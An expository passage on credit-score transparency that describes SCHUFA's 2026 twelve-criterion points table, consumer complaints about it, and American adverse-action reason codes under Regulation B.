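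### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA adopted a more readable model on a national scale on 17 March 2026, when it replaced a scoring method dating from 2016 with a points table of twelve criteria. The old method used about 250 data points according to Huertas's analysis for the law firm PwC Legal, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, and around 100 criteria according to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026). Huertas and Hesse may be counting different things, since a newspaper report reprinted by the trade association BIIA describes the twelve criteria as a selection from 250 possible ones.

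SCHUFA calculated its old industry scores by assigning people to statistical groups whose members had similar data in the past. The new method only adds up the points a person gets for each criterion, giving a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA attributes the change to new consumer habits, such as small loans and comparison websites, and to people's wish to control their data. It describes the reform as voluntary, but Huertas notes that commentators thought the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice had left it little choice.

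The criterion with the most points is payment disruptions, meaning bills or loans that a person failed to pay as agreed. SCHUFA publishes the points for each stage:

| Situation | Points | Below the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No payment disruption | 264 | 0 |
| Unpaid disruption | No score at all | – |
| Just resolved | 100 | 164 |
| Resolved one year ago | 135 | 129 |
| Resolved two years ago | 152 | 112 |

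SCHUFA stores a resolved disruption for three years. Somebody who pays an overdue bill therefore regains 52 points over two years, then another 112 when SCHUFA deletes the entry, provided that nothing else counts against her. No explanation of the old method would have let her plan around that date. The table also shows that SCHUFA calculates no score while a disruption is unpaid. It tells companies only that the person has one or more unpaid disruptions.

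Other criteria are just as easy to read and sometimes surprising. For instalment loans, people get 9 points if they have none, 19 if they have repaid one in full, and 0 if they are still repaying one or if a loan ended badly. Someone who takes out her first loan therefore loses 9 points, but once she has repaid it, she has 10 more than if she had never borrowed. For time at the current address, SCHUFA gives 0 points for the first seven months and 6 after that. The points then rise each year to 63 in the tenth year, then to 75 at 15 years and 94 at 20. Someone who moves after 20 years loses all 94, more than half of what she would lose for a payment disruption she had just resolved.

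SCHUFA has published much less about how well the score predicts. Huertas reports SCHUFA's statement that tests by corporate customers confirmed a high level of accuracy, but gives no figures. The figures SCHUFA did release compare the new score with the old one: 83% of people stay in the same class, 9% move up and 8% move down, most commonly from "excellent" to "good". If these percentages apply to all of the more than 68 million people on whom SCHUFA holds data, over five million moved down. Like the fidelity of a surrogate, the 83% measures agreement between two models, and it doesn't show which of them was right about the other 17%. The reform is therefore good evidence that a large bureau can run a readable score, but poor evidence of how much accuracy is lost by making a score readable.

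The reform also weakens the argument that lenders and bureaus need secrecy to stop rivals from copying them. Anyone can copy SCHUFA's formula, but a rival would still lack the records on 68 million people needed to calculate their scores.

### Why people still found it opaque

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, collected complaints about the new score from its members' advice centres between March and May 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people whose rating fell even though their finances and payment habits hadn't changed, and who couldn't find out why. One man had more than €300,000 in accessible funds and no debts, but a score of only 695. The advice centres pass on particularly striking cases, so vzbv warns that the report can't show how common these problems are.

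People found the score opaque even though they could add it up themselves, partly because many of them were asking about a change in their rating. Being able to read the new model isn't enough to explain such a change if the old model was unreadable. The table shows a woman why she has 695 points now, but to learn why her rating dropped from "excellent" to "good", she would also need the old method. Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, describes that method as a closely guarded trade secret.

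Other people understood the table and objected to it. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. SCHUFA's published answer is that, statistically, people who have lived at an address only briefly are more likely to have payment difficulties. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why 20 years should be worth 94 points rather than 40, and SCHUFA doesn't publish the counts behind the points. The small lender could justify the 52-point gap in its example by publishing its counts, 720 to 40 and 180 to 60.

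Counts alone would not settle the matter, because the points for one criterion depend on which others are in the table. If young people repay less often and move more often, years at an address can take over part of the effect of age when the developers leave age out. A 22-year-old told his advice centre that SCHUFA was treating the ordinary circumstances of his age as risk factors. Someone his age who has never left his parents' home can get all 94 points for the address criterion, while someone who has just moved for a first job gets none. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, a consumer centre says it is only partly true that the score disadvantages younger people.

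Readable criteria can also change how people behave. Some people told vzbv that they felt forced to consider their score before switching to a cheaper bank or telephone provider. A bureau might welcome people paying their bills on time to earn points, but staying with an expensive bank doesn't make them better borrowers.

Mistakes in the data are easier to spot in a table of twelve criteria, though not always easier to correct. One person noticed that SCHUFA was wrong about how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would correct the entry only if he supplied a registration certificate, which he had to pay for. It did not tell him where the wrong entry had come from. In a separate position paper, *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, vzbv calls for bureaus to notify people whenever a company reports a payment disruption about them, so that they can object before the next refusal.

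### A readable score beside unreadable ones

A points table explains a refusal only if the company used the score it produces. By March 2026, according to Huertas, about a quarter of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's older industry scores had switched to the new one, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. A person can therefore add up her points for the twelve criteria correctly and still learn nothing about the score her bank used.

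In September 2026, reporters from Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster NDR found further SCHUFA scores and data. SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025, and Hesse reports that they request it about 300 times a week. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) reports that this score uses different features and weights. It also reports that business customers can buy summaries drawn from up to 40 features, such as the number of a person's existing loans. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score.

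IT Finanzmagazin, which had praised the reform, accepts that a bank must judge a €500,000 mortgage differently from a €5,000 consumer loan, but complains that people can't see these additional tools. SCHUFA could provide a separate mortgage score and still keep it readable by publishing a second points table. Schaaf reports that since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most. In June, vzbv was still asking whether the new German provision would reliably cover every score that companies buy from outside.

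SCHUFA's table also leaves out the lender's own rules. Regional banks add their own factors, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung notes, and each company decides what score is good enough. An applicant with 695 points can't tell from the table whether 94 more would have got her the loan.

### American reason codes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. A lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the minimum score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so it avoids the European argument over what counts as a solely automated decision. If the lender used a credit score from a bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it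 to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

Points tables suit this duty well. The official commentary on Regulation B describes a way to choose the reasons: take applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, average their points for each feature, and find the features on which the refused applicant fell furthest below. Four of the small lender's 32 cases score exactly 10 under its points table, which gives the following comparison:

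| | Income | Missed payments | Address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Average of those who just pass | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The lender would give "missed payments" as the reason. The commentary also allows a comparison with the averages for all applicants, here 5, 2 and 2.5, which gives the same result. Lenders keep a numbered list of standard phrases, called reason codes, for such results. Like an attribution, a reason code is not advice on how to get approved. One more year at her address would get this applicant approved, but her address isn't among the reasons.

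A complex model has no column of points to average, because the effect of one fact can depend on the others. The lender first has to calculate attributions, for example with the Shapley method that researchers at Wells Fargo developed for this purpose. It must then choose whom to compare the applicant with and how to combine her facts with another person's, whereas a points table requires only the first choice.

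The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the closest item on the regulation's sample form if the real reason was something else. Both statements interpret the Act and the regulation, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the agency withdrew the statements.

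The applicant may still learn very little. The commentary requires a lender to name a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, but the lender does not have to explain how or why it counted against her. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. A German who has just moved can at least see from SCHUFA's table that she will gain 6 points after seven months.
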